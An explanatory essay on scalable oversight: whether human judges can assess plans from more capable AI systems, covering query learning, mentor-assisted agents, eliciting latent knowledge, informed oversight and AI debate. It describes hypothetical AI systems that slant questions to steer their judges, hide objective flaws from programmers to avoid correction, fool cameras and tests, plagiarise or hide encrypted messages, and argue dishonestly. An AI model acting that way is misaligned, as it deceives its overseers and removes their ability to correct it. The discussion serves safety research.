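Leike himself lists several exceptions. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell what is in them without expensive laboratory equipment, so many poor products are sold. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether one is genuine. Someone who controls only the randomness used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model that a reviewer unfamiliar with the trick will miss. Leike also leaves open how much easier it is to check a program than to write it when the reviewer can't run it. A judge asked about an irreversible plan is in the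 same position, since the plan can't be tried first.

Wentworth doubts that checking is generally easier than solving. Computer scientists widely believe this is true for a large class of problems called NP, but NP is defined as the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. Anyone can write a program that stops, but no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Wentworth's more practical objection is that people check only the properties they notice. A chair may feel comfortable in the shop but give its owner a sore neck months later, because the owner never thought to check the angle of their head.

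Christiano responded to the programming example by saying he would send back any program whose behaviour wasn't obvious and ask for a clearer one. He added that security flaws may be very hard to find, but AI systems could point them out, and a person can usually confirm a flaw once shown it. This is a good reply when a clearer version exists, but Yudkowsky claims that none will exist for the plans that matter most.

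Much of this dispute is about whether checking a plan is easier than devising it, but a judge needs checking to be within their ability. If devising a plan has a difficulty of 50 and checking it has a difficulty of 20, checking is much easier, as Christiano and Leike say, but a judge whose limit is 10 still can't do it. Checking may already be getting hard in programming, even though its results are unusually easy to test. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write code, describes verification as now the harder problem. Any automatic check only approximates what a person intended, and training a system to pass the check widens the difference.

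Leike has also accepted part of the worry. In January 2026 he wrote that people could still read and understand what models produced, but that many current methods would not work in the same way once they couldn't, which he called an unsolved problem. He hopes people won't have to solve it themselves, because they can build an AI researcher of roughly human ability, check its work, and let it work out how to align anything stronger. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagree more about whether people will have to judge a superintelligent plan than about whether they could.

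Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, raise a similar difficulty about the police, who are starting to use language models to summarise evidence and reports. To find an error in such an analysis, an officer must either already know the right analysis, in which case the system wasn't needed, or work it out, which takes the time the system was supposed to save. An officer who does neither can only review the output superficially.

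Their dilemma assumes that checking takes about as much work as doing, which seems more plausible for a summary of a long case file than for a sudoku. It also applies less to asking someone what they meant than to asking them to review a system's work. Relins and Birks think human oversight works for narrower tools, such as one that gives a risk score, because the officer adds knowledge that the tool lacks. Someone who says they didn't mean a doll also adds information the system lacks, so their answer isn't redundant, and they don't have to check the system's reasoning to give it. The dilemma applies again when they can't say what they want without first working out what the plan would do.

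### Steering the answer

So far the system has had no preference about what the judge says, but Yudkowsky argues in *User manipulation* that by default it will have one. A system that tries to carry out its user's instructions expects to succeed more often if they are easy, so it has a reason to obtain easy instructions. Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, traces this to the formula the system maximises. If the system's actions can change the user's reply, then maximising the formula includes changing that reply.

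Suppose the system can fulfil "smiles" with probability 0.99 and "happiness" with probability 0.60. If the judge chooses "smiles" with probability *q*, the system's overall chance of success is

0.99*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) = 0.60 + 0.39*q*.

A plain question might give *q* = 0.05 and a success rate of 62%. A slanted question that raised *q* to 0.80 would give a success rate of 91%. A system that chooses the wording that scores best would therefore ask the slanted question, even if it had no dislike of the judge and no hidden purpose.

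One remedy is to treat the judge's goal as fixed before the question is asked, and the answer only as evidence about that goal. Slanting the question would then only give the system worse evidence. But this depends on the system accurately modeling how people arrive at their answers. A system that wrongly modeled its slanted question as neutral would take the reply at face value, like the learner that assumed an error rate of 10%.

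Steering doesn't require false statements either. *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes an AI that is constrained to be honest at every step but can choose which possible worlds to show people. It designs a world that looks irresistible and hides something horrible. A system that asks questions has a similar choice. "Smiles" and "happiness" differ on the doll at 2 and on many plans beyond 10. If the system would score better with "smiles", it can skip the question about the doll, which the judge could have answered, and ask instead about a plan at 40 that looks delightful.

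The system might also avoid asking. Taylor and colleagues point out that programmers who discover a mistake in a system's objective will want to repair it. The system is unlikely to achieve its current objective if they give it a different one, so a system that understands this has an incentive to hide the mistake.

Christiano thinks researchers can study this sort of deception in advance, in systems too weak to do much damage. Yudkowsky expects that training against it in small experiments would produce local fixes that would almost certainly break in a superintelligent system. People could also choose the questions themselves and insist on seeing the doll. But then somebody would have to think of the doll, and the system was supposed to ask the questions because people often don't think of such things.

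## Mathematical results on questions that people cannot answer

Mathematicians can prove how many questions a system will need to ask if its questions are honest and the answers are correct. The proofs also show exactly what goes wrong when the judge has no answer.

### Saying "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, studied a learner that may decline to answer but must never be wrong. It starts with a set of hypotheses *H*, one of which is true. Each round then goes as follows:

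1. The learner meets a case, which an opponent may have picked to be as awkward as possible.
2. It either labels the case or says "I don't know".
3. If it gives a wrong label, the whole run counts as a failure.
4. If it said "I don't know", it finds out the correct label.

To succeed, the learner must also say "I don't know" fewer than a fixed number of times, whatever cases arrive. Each "I don't know" amounts to a disambiguation query, and the judge supplies the label. The opponent in the first step makes the guarantee strong enough for a system that acts in the world, because such a system's choices affect which cases it meets next.

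In the simplest method, the learner labels a case only when all the remaining hypotheses give it the same label, and otherwise asks for the label. As with the photographs of tanks, every answer rules out at least one hypothesis, so a learner that starts with |*H*| hypotheses asks at most |*H*| − 1 questions.

"Happiness" and its three rivals from the distance model make a set of four:

| Case | Happiness | Smiles | Pleasant sensations | Happiness, but only in human-like minds |
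|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smiling doll | no | yes | no | no |
| A smiling person on a drug that never wears off | no | yes | yes | no |
| A happy mind of a design nobody has yet imagined | yes | no | yes | no |

Suppose people meant "happiness" and the cases come in this order. The first two answers rule out one rival each, as before, and the answer about the strange mind rules out the last. That takes three questions, the most that four hypotheses can require. If the strange mind came first, the answer about it would rule out two rivals, and two questions would be enough.

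Li and colleagues imagine a bar where one regular starts fights and another prevents them, and the owner wants to predict whether a given group will fight. With ten regulars there are 1,024 possible groups but only 90 possible pairings of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the owner needs at most 89 answers rather than one for each group.

A learner can also work out some answers without asking. In another of their examples, three numbers describe each road on a map, and the road's cost is a weighted sum of them. The driver doesn't know the weights. If road (1, 1, 1) costs 3 and road (1, 0, 0) costs 1, then road (0, 1, 1) must cost 2, because its numbers are the first road's minus the second's. The driver cannot work out the cost of road (0, 0, 1) from those two roads and has to try it.

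If the value of a plan worked like this, a few answers about familiar plans would determine the value of a very strange one, as long as it only recombined features the judge had already weighed. A plan with a new feature would be like road (0, 0, 1).

### A question with no answer

Suppose nobody can say whether they meant to include the strange mind. After asking, the learner still has two hypotheses, so it will keep saying "I don't know" about every such mind, and the limit of three no longer holds. It hasn't made a mistake, and if doing nothing is safe, it does no harm. But if a tenth of the useful plans involve such minds, it can never carry out that tenth on its own.

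The result is worse if the judge guesses. A guess of "no" eliminates "happiness", the true hypothesis. Only one hypothesis then remains, so the learner makes no more queries and confidently mislabels every happy mind of an unfamiliar design.

The learner could make the guess itself. *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions* (Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, 2010) analyses learners that may make some mistakes so that they say "I don't know" less often. For example, suppose the true rule is a list of conditions that must all hold, drawn from 40 yes-or-no features. According to Li and colleagues, a learner that guesses will make at most 41 mistakes, while one that must never be wrong may need on the order of a million questions. However, the learner that guesses improves only because it finds out when it was wrong. If nobody can judge the strange mind, nobody can tell the learner that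 its guess about that mind was wrong.

Another option is to avoid such questions. *Reliable prediction*, which discusses systems that predict people's answers, warns that a learner looking for the most ambiguous question may ask a "weird" one. It mentions drawing questions only from a realistic model of what might come up. The judge would then not have to assess the strange mind, but neither of the last two hypotheses would be ruled out.

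All of these guarantees assume *realizability*, which means that the true hypothesis belongs to *H*. Suppose people actually wanted happiness that the happy person had freely chosen, which none of the four hypotheses captures. The method can detect a missing hypothesis if an answer contradicts every remaining hypothesis. This never happens with yes-or-no questions, because the learner asks a question only when some remaining hypotheses imply yes and others imply no, so either answer matches at least one of them. The learner will therefore finish with a single wrong hypothesis and no evidence that it is wrong.

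Random mistakes by the judge are easier to handle. Li and colleagues' formula for learning the bias of a coin also gives the number of people to survey. With 185 independent answers, the learner can be 95% confident that its estimate of the share of people who would say yes is within 10 percentage points of the true share. But a misunderstanding that everybody shares won't average out, however many answers the learner collects.

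### Asking a mentor what to do

Instead of asking whether a plan is good, an agent could ask an experienced supervisor, or *mentor*, what they would do in its place. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, imagine an agent that faces *T* situations in turn. In each one it either acts by itself or asks the mentor, who shows it an action. Let *μ*ₜ be the probability that the action in situation *t* avoids an irreparable disaster, given that none has happened yet. The overall chance of avoiding disaster is then the product

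*μ*₁ × *μ*₂ × … × *μ*_T.

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The goal is for regret to approach zero as *T* grows, while the agent asks about a shrinking share of situations.

The paper first proves that no method can achieve this in general. Its construction can be illustrated with numbers by dividing the possible situations into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in any other. If the agent faces a million situations but asks in only 1,000 of the sections, it has to guess about 900,000 times and is wrong about half the time. Its chance of surviving the resulting 450,000 risks is about 1 in 77,000, while a mentor who always knows the safe action never fails.

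The agent can succeed if experience in one situation carries over to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues assume that copying the mentor's action from another situation adds a risk of at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, for some constant *L*. They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a set that standard methods can learn. Their agent asks for help at random now and then, and it limits the number of mistakes it makes by giving more weight to the policies that best match the mentor's past answers. It limits the harm from each mistake by also asking whenever a situation is too far from every one in which the mentor took the action it is considering.

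Becoming independent can take a very long time. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on the number of questions over *T* situations grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million situations, this gives about 100,000 questions when *n* is 1 and about 720,000 when *n* is 10.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the result to agents that must earn high rewards as well as avoid disaster in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). They begin with a choice called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that learns only by trying has no safe way to find out which is which. They prove that if the agent has a mentor, under similar assumptions about learning, its average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less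 and less often.

A mentor doesn't have to understand the agent's plans, which avoids much of the difficulty with queries. The mentor always has an answer, because anybody in a given situation will do something. But these theorems compare the agent only with the mentor. If the mentor has a 60% chance of avoiding disaster, an agent with no regret has a 60% chance too. The 2024 paper recommends a mentor who is almost always safe and suggests that it may be better to avoid the application where no such mentor exists.

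### Keeping the worst case in mind

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that avoids certain disasters even if nobody can describe or immediately recognise them. The agent weights many models of the world by how well they have predicted events so far. If it is "95% pessimistic", it takes the most probable models until they hold more than 95% of the total weight, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. It hands the decision to a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every plan might be worth nothing.

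For any event that has never happened, such as the release of a particular gas, the proof pairs the true model of the world with a second model that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Nothing the agent observes before then can favour one model over the other, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent keeps considering both and avoids releasing the gas. A learner that had to settle on one hypothesis would be stuck here, but this agent is careful because it cannot rule out the second model.

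In symbols, let *β* be the degree of pessimism, *w* the agent's initial weight on the true model, and *c* the twin's weight as a fraction of *w*. The chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − *β*)/(*cw*).

If *w* is 0.01, *c* is 0.1 and *β* is 0.99999, this comes to 1%.

The theorem again assumes realizability, meaning that the true model and the mentor's policy are among those the agent considers. The event must also be simple enough for the agent's models to detect. In general, nobody could compute the agent's choices. The agent is equally cautious about good events that have never happened, such as the first cure for a disease. The mentor can still cause an unprecedented event, so people must trust the mentor not to cause a disaster.

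Cohen and Hutter also distinguish between acting safely and spotting danger. A mentor who watches the agent and steps in when something looks wrong may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster. The same person might never carry out that sequence, because it is too complicated to do by accident. People may therefore be good mentors for a system even if they cannot judge its plans.

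### The diamond and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a case in which the judge fully understands the question but can't see the answer. An AI controls the locks and machinery of a vault that holds a diamond. Its predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The AI then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people.

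Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because of the picture, then information about the picture must be somewhere in its calculations. The researchers want to train a second part, the reporter, to use those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

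The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases that people can judge with confidence and hope that it stays honest on the others, but at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training. The *direct translator* translates what the predictor has inferred about the room into human terms. The *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after seeing the actions and the video.

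| Case | Direct translator | Human simulator | Person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The locks stop the thief | diamond is there | diamond is there | diamond is there |
| The thief leaves an empty pedestal in full view | diamond is gone | diamond is gone | diamond is gone |
| The thief leaves a perfect picture in front of the camera | diamond is gone | diamond is there | diamond is there |

The two reporters are hypotheses about what counts as a correct answer. They give the same answers in the first two cases, and a million more cases like those would not distinguish them. The third case distinguishes them, but its label comes from a person who believes the picture, so it rules out the direct translator. Like the hypothesis "whatever the judge would approve", the human simulator fits every answer people give, so asking the same people more questions can never produce evidence against it.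 Any mistakes they make on the easy cases will be evidence for it.

Christiano and colleagues alternated between two roles. A "builder" proposes a way to train the honest reporter, and a "breaker" looks for a plausible world in which it fails. One of the builder's proposals is to let a trusted person operate the vault and try to fool the others. Suppose a person could think of 100 flaws in the camera software. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer considers flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nothing is wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that simulates the observer will get this case wrong.

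The breaker replies with a better simulator, which reasons as a person would after checking all 100 flaws. It answers correctly about every operator's trick. Later, the AI disturbs the camera's memory by using a fact about transistors that no person knows, and the new simulator reports that all is well. Giving the operator AI assistants would help people discover more such facts. But training a predictor may find useful patterns with less effort than science needs to explain them, so the predictor could still have knowledge that people lack.

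Another proposal keeps the labels unchanged and penalises complicated reporters. This favours honesty only if the direct translator is simpler than the human simulator. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. If the model of human thinking takes 1,000 lines of code and the dictionary takes 200, the penalty favours the direct translator. But a more powerful predictor might represent the room in terms of atoms or fields, or in ways that nobody can name, and the dictionary might then take 5,000 lines. People would be no harder to simulate, so the penalty would favour the human simulator.

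None of this proves that training will produce the human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it fails, even an unlikely one, because they want methods that keep working however capable AI becomes. They also left some ideas open, such as penalising reporters that take a long time to compute their answers. Still, people understand what it means for a diamond to be missing, so the example suggests that queries could fail as soon as a system can fool the cameras, long before it proposes anything that people find hard to imagine.

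### Giving credit for what the judge believed

If a judge gives a wrong answer because they misunderstood what happened, a learner that knows about the misunderstanding can still use the answer. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but sometimes only hovered between the ball and the camera. People watching the video thought it had succeeded and rewarded it. A learner that assumes they saw correctly learns to hover, but one that knows what they believed can conclude that they want the hand to grasp the ball.

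In their model, the value of a piece of behaviour is a weighted sum of its features. Let *λ*ᵢ be how strongly feature *i* is really present, *ε*ᵢ how strongly the judge believes it is present, and *R*ᵢ how much the judge values it. Then

true value = Σᵢ *λ*ᵢ*R*ᵢ, and judge's rating = Σᵢ *ε*ᵢ*R*ᵢ.

The learner knows the ratings and the beliefs and has to work out the *R*ᵢ. Suppose there are two features, "the hand grasps the ball" and "the hand scratches the ball", and the judge rates three videos:

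| Video | What happened | What the judge believed | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no grasp, no scratch | grasp, no scratch | 5 |
| 2 | grasp and scratch | grasp, no scratch | 5 |
| 3 | grasp, no scratch | grasp and scratch | 2 |

The first two videos show that a grasp is worth 5, but any value for a scratch would fit them. The learner can therefore still change *R* in a way that alters the value of real behaviour without altering any rating. The third video removes this ambiguity, because 5 plus the value of a scratch must equal 2, so a scratch is worth −3. Although the judge was wrong about every video, the learner now knows both values and can work out that the behaviour in the second video was worth 2, not 5.

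Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if every possible combination of features is a weighted sum of combinations that the judge has believed they were seeing. This is why the driver could work out the cost of an untried road. If a technology that people don't understand matters to them only through things they already have views on, such as pain or freedom, a learner could work out its value from their ratings of much simpler cases. But a learner can't work out the value of a feature that no judge has ever believed they were seeing, as with road (0, 0, 1), unless it has other information about what people value.

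This gives one of the clearest accounts of when a mistaken judge is still useful, but it is demanding to apply. Whoever builds the learner must know which features are really present and which ones the judge thinks are present. In the vault example, they would need both the direct translator and the human simulator, and would have to know which is which. In 2024, Lang and others published toy examples that described a belief as a probability for every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic for people and use features instead. They also show that an approximate model can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model from large AI systems, but have not yet tested this.

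### Where the information would come from

Some researchers responded to the vault problem by trying to show that no automatic method could solve it from easy cases alone. Suppose a method starts with cases that people can label, never gives a false yes, and always gives a correct yes for at least one case that people could not label. Its users could add that case to the labelled ones and run the method again. By repeating this, they might extend a human concept to every possible case, including cases that nobody understands.

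The researchers found this hard to believe, because extending a concept often depends on what people want it for. Suppose an operation turned a pet dog into its exact mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog would look healthy, but it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. A mirror-image diamond, however, would be as good as the original. If the people who supplied the labels had never heard of mirror-image molecules, it is unclear how a method could learn from their labels to accept the diamond and reject the dog, since the labels don't seem to contain the information needed. The researchers called this argument a step towards an impossibility proof and admitted that they didn't have one.

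One reply was that a program can keep improving forever without learning to handle every case. Suppose a program can classify short essays, and each round of improvement lets it handle essays with one more blank space at the end, which it does by deleting the space. It would improve in every round but never learn to classify a long essay.

Other replies concerned the repetition. A method that treats its own conclusions as new labels gains no evidence, because the original labels and its assumptions already implied everything it concludes. It may also add errors. If each round is right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, the chance that 100 rounds are all right is 37%. The researchers answered that repetition might still be a slow way to derive what the labels already implied.

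This kind of argument can also prove too much. For any set of labels, one can invent two worlds that match all of them but disagree about the next case, and a method that must never be wrong would have to decline that case in both. The same reasoning would seem to rule out learning to tell cats from dogs, which machines do very well. They can do it because they favour some hypotheses over others, and "knows what it knows" learning likewise gets its guarantee from the assumption that the truth lies in *H*. The learner's starting assumptions can therefore supply the missing information, but labels on easy cases can't fully check whether those assumptions match what people care about.

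A more practical reply was that the method could decline unclear cases. A planner needs only one good plan that is clearly safe, not a verdict on every arrangement of molecules. The researchers objected that knowing when to decline also takes some knowledge of people's values. A cautious method could refuse anything that involves mirror images, but someone would still have to foresee the next problem of this kind.

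### Searching for plans that look good

If a system searches through enough plans, it can find a bad one that fools even a judge who is nearly always right. Stuart Armstrong made this argument in 2014 with siren worlds, the attractive but horrible futures mentioned earlier. If such futures are possible, an unlimited search for the future that looks best may find one even if no AI designed it. Armstrong therefore preferred to limit the search, even imperfectly.

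Critics asked why a world that scores very highly on looking good should be less likely to *be* good than one that scores moderately. One answer was that the risk depends on how rare acceptable worlds and siren worlds are. Suppose one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren world. A random sample of 10¹⁰⁵ worlds would contain about 100,000 acceptable worlds and almost certainly no siren worlds. A search of every possible world would include the siren worlds, and the judge would choose one because they look better than all the others.

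The same judge can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another. Suppose a judge passes every good plan and 1% of bad ones.

| | People's proposals | Plans from a search |
|---|---|---|
| Plans | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Good plans, all of which pass | 50 | 1,000 |
| Bad plans that pass | 0.5 on average | 9,990 |
| Share of passed plans that are good | 99% | 9% |

The share of good plans among those that pass falls because good plans are rarer in the search, not because the search is larger. If half of the million plans were good, 99% of those that passed would still be good. Critics could fairly ask for evidence that good plans would be rarer in practice. If they are, the judge could pass no more than about one bad plan in 99,000 for the result to be as reliable as it was with people's proposals. The table also treats the judge's mistakes as random. A search that favours plans the judge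 likes would tend to find the bad plans that look good, and the judge would pass more than 1% of those.

A second judge with the same error rate, but whose mistakes were independent of the first judge's, would pass only about 100 of the 9,990 bad plans that the first judge passed, and 91% of the plans that passed both judges would be good. If the second judge had the same blind spots as the first, all 9,990 would pass. Asking the judge an answerable question before the search could also help. If the judge's answer about the smiling doll ruled out the goal behind 900,000 of the bad plans, the search would no longer produce them. The first judge alone would then pass 1,000 good plans and 990 bad ones.

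## Proposals for asking questions that people can still answer

An answer about a smiling doll can rule out a bad goal before a search begins, but someone has to find a question like that for every bad goal. Researchers have proposed several ways to find these questions when people can't follow the plans themselves, and one example is enough to compare them.

Taylor and colleagues imagine a machine learning system that looks for a cure for Parkinson's disease. Suppose the system offers an injection that works by a mechanism no biologist understands. The system learned what recovery means from the records of patients with other diseases. In those records, the patients who recovered were the same patients who passed every test for recovery that doctors could run. The records therefore fit two hypotheses, "patients recover" and "patients pass every test for recovery".

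They disagree about an injection that makes scans and movement tests look normal while the nerve cells keep dying. An agent that searches millions of substances for the best test results may find one that acts only on whatever the tests measure, without anyone intending it. The doctors who must judge the injection can't see the cells, and they lack the knowledge, and perhaps the concepts, to follow its mechanism.

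### Asking about the patients

The doctors could consider consequences without understanding how the injection works. Would they call patients cured if the patients passed every test but their nerve cells kept dying? Any doctor would say no, which rules out "patients pass every test" as the meaning of "cured".

Once the goal is settled in words, the agent must still connect "cured" to the cells and not to the test results, and the doctors must find out which kind of injection they have. Christiano and colleagues suggest asking why a good result looks good. A chair usually looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 because nothing has happened to it. If somebody has swapped it for an identical chair, that explanation is wrong, even if the swap used physics that no person knows. The doctors could likewise ask whether a patient's hand is steady because the nerve cells are working. If the agent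 says no, they can reject the injection without learning what it does instead.

This means the doctors don't have to understand the mechanism, but they still need an honest answer about a fact they can't check. An agent trained on doctors' judgments may report what a doctor would conclude from the tests, like the human simulator in the diamond vault. More tests would help only until the agent found a way around them. Taylor and colleagues doubt that increasingly elaborate sensors would keep up with a highly capable system.

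Even an honest answer would leave out some harms. Christiano and colleagues describe tiny machines that sit in a person's nerve cells and influence behaviour in ways that look random. The questions they propose would not reveal these machines, because the questions cover only things that people already have words for. An injection could heal the nerve cells and leave something similar behind.

### Asking for a report

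The agent might volunteer what the doctors didn't think to ask. Taylor and colleagues use the term *informed oversight* for the general problem of training a system to act in ways that its overseer can assess accurately. Even an overseer who is cleverer than the system can miss what it has done. For example, a program that writes novels could plagiarise one and reword it so that a text search finds nothing. A reader who had both books would notice at once, but would need to know which book to compare.

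One suggestion is to train the system to produce a report along with each action. For the novel, it would list the works it borrowed from, and it would earn credit for an informative list even if the list exposed plagiarism. For the injection, it would list everything the drug changes in the body. If the list showed that the drug raises the chemical the brain scan detects without involving the nerve cells, the doctors would know to disregard the scan.

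A good enough report would tell the doctors which hypothesis the injection satisfies, because it could supply missing knowledge and point to hidden facts. But it is hard to decide what a report must contain. Taylor and colleagues add a second offence, in which a system that draws cats hides encrypted messages in the pictures. Even a more intelligent overseer may have no practical way to tell these pictures from ordinary ones. A list of borrowed books would not reveal the messages, and a report designed for both offences might miss a third that nobody had considered. The doctors also have to grade the reports, and they can give credit only for information they recognise as true and relevant.

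### Breaking the question into smaller ones

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question, and a person then decides which gave the most true and useful information. Because one system's gain is the other's loss, each could have a reason to expose what the other gets wrong or leaves out.

Suppose Alice, one of the systems, says the injection cures patients, and Bob says it doesn't. Alice points to the brain scans. Bob replies that the scans detect a chemical that the injection produces directly. Alice denies this, and Bob names an experiment in which dead cells gave the same reading after treatment. The doctors can now repeat one experiment instead of studying the whole mechanism.

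*Amplification* breaks the question into parts without an opponent. Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher, described it on the podcast AXRP (2021). A person trains a model to imitate them on small tasks, then does a larger task by giving parts of it to the model. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together, and so on. If each task splits into ten, six levels of splitting cover a million small tasks, although nobody does more than a few of them.

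Debate needs surprisingly little of the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, study a judge who reads only part of the transcript. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer, Alice's result for that step and the two inputs to it. For a calculation with *s* steps, this takes at most

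log₂ *s* + 3 bits.

A calculation of about a million steps needs 23 bits, and one of a billion needs 33, so the method handles the problem of size very well. However, the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, and therefore that Bob will always find any mistake.

The doctors' other obstacles are harder to remove. They can learn facts from a debate, as long as they can follow the ideas in each step, but they still can't see the cells. The debate also has to end with something they can check. An injection that satisfies the hypothesis "patients pass every test" will pass that check too, unless Bob can find a new test or argue, from facts the doctors already accept, that the cells must be dying.

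As with the vault, explaining an outcome may take more compute than predicting it. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. They think the explanatory model could easily take much more compute to train. The agent may likewise have learned from data that the injection works, without learning anything it could turn into a short argument.

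### A mistake nobody can find

People who took both sides in practice debates found a more general weakness. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, although neither knows where the mistake is. They call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two primes. The honest debater runs a standard test, which shows that the number has smaller factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and argues:

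1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X*.
2. It has no prime factor above *X*.
3. Therefore it has no prime factors.

The honest debater knows that at least one of the first two claims is false, but would have to find a factor to know which. The dishonest debater can likewise reply that the honest proof must contain a mistake they can't locate. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since a judge could learn that factoring a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found it harder to tell good arguments from bad ones in physics.

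In their method for building a bad argument, the debater picks a claim that would probably be true if the desired conclusion were true, and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues that this claim supports the conclusion, then defends the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the argument contains many reasonable-looking claims and probably a few false ones. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge checks 20 at random, the judge has a 2% chance of finding it.

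An honest argument can have the same form. An expert may be right to feel 90% sure of something because of long experience, yet be unable to write a proof that a layperson could check. Similarly, according to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an argument may be short in a form an AI can judge but impossibly long in a form people can judge. In the injection case, Alice might offer 1,000 steps of unfamiliar chemistry, and Bob might reply that one of them is probably wrong without being able to say which. The doctors would see much the same debate whether or not the injection worked.

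Barnes and Christiano believe amplification has this problem too. Breaking an argument into small pieces doesn't help much if every piece looks fine but a single bad one ruins the conclusion.

### Debates that allow for doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change what Bob has to do. He no longer needs to find the mistake. A round goes as follows:

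1. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob gives each one a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They debate that claim in the same way, until they reach one that a person can judge.

Suppose Alice's case for the injection needs all 100 of its claims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a probability of 99%. Under a simplified scoring rule, Alice could say that one of these numbers is too low and gain 0.01 if the claim is true, or lose 0.99 if it is false. Her average gain is

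0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.

She can't benefit from a mistake she can't find. Bob's numbers are also compatible with rejecting the injection, because one false claim is enough to ruin her case.

But Bob could also give 99% to each claim if all 100 were true, and Alice would lose an argument she ought to win. The method therefore requires *stability*, which means that small changes in the probabilities must not change the conclusion. If the case for the injection held as long as at least 60 of 100 independent experiments were right, 99% for each would leave little doubt. To reject the case, Bob would have to give many experiments probabilities far too low, and Alice could challenge one of them.

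An honest Alice can always win if her argument is stable and she can settle its parts. A dishonest Alice loses on average even if her argument is unstable, and Bob needs only somewhat more computing power than she does. The method therefore protects people from bad arguments but rejects some good ones. An earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that left an error in the main theorem, and three of the present authors found and corrected the error.

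This helps with the injection only if the evidence is independent. A hundred laboratories might all report living cells because they used the same dye and the injection affected it.

A method from October 2026 is simpler. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let Bob either choose one of Alice's smaller claims to debate or show that her conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in them. If he shows that it is too sensitive, she loses. Suppose both sides agree to accept the injection if most of 99 experiments support it:

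| Alice says that | Experiments she must be wrong about if most don't support it | Bob's chance of finding one with a random pick |
|---|---|---|
| 66 of 99 support it | at least 17 | at least 26% |
| 50 of 99 support it | at least 1 | possibly only 2% |

Bob can check the larger majority by sampling, and he can reject a majority of one as too sensitive, even though it is still a majority. If each experiment rests on 99 further claims, and each of those on 99 more, the full argument has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Bob has at least a one in four chance of success at each of the three levels, he has at least a one in 64 chance of catching a dishonest Alice in each debate. Over about 300 debates, each ending in one human judgment, he would catch her 99% of the time.

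In this version, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and the guarantee holds for every question separately. The 2025 method guarantees only that a dishonest Alice loses on average across many questions, and Bob's best reply depends on her strategy. The newer paper also proves that a method that uses people only as a source of verdicts can't need substantially fewer of them than this one does. Any large improvement would have to use knowledge of how people reach their verdicts.

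### When the judge is wrong at the last step

All of these proofs treat the judge's answers to the smallest questions as the standard of truth. Irving describes debate and amplification as quick ways to get the result of a huge calculation without doing all of it. If people's answers are biased, the full calculation may be unsafe, in which case getting its result faster doesn't help. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from UK AISI, a British government institute that studies AI risks, therefore lists good human input as a separate requirement, along with a solution to obfuscated arguments.

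A possible defence is to let Bob replace some of the judge's answers. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* assumes that people are wrong about at most a small share of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may change that share of the answers to whatever suits him, and Alice wins only if her argument still holds after his changes. If the share is 1% and there are 10,000 equally common questions, he can replace 100 answers.

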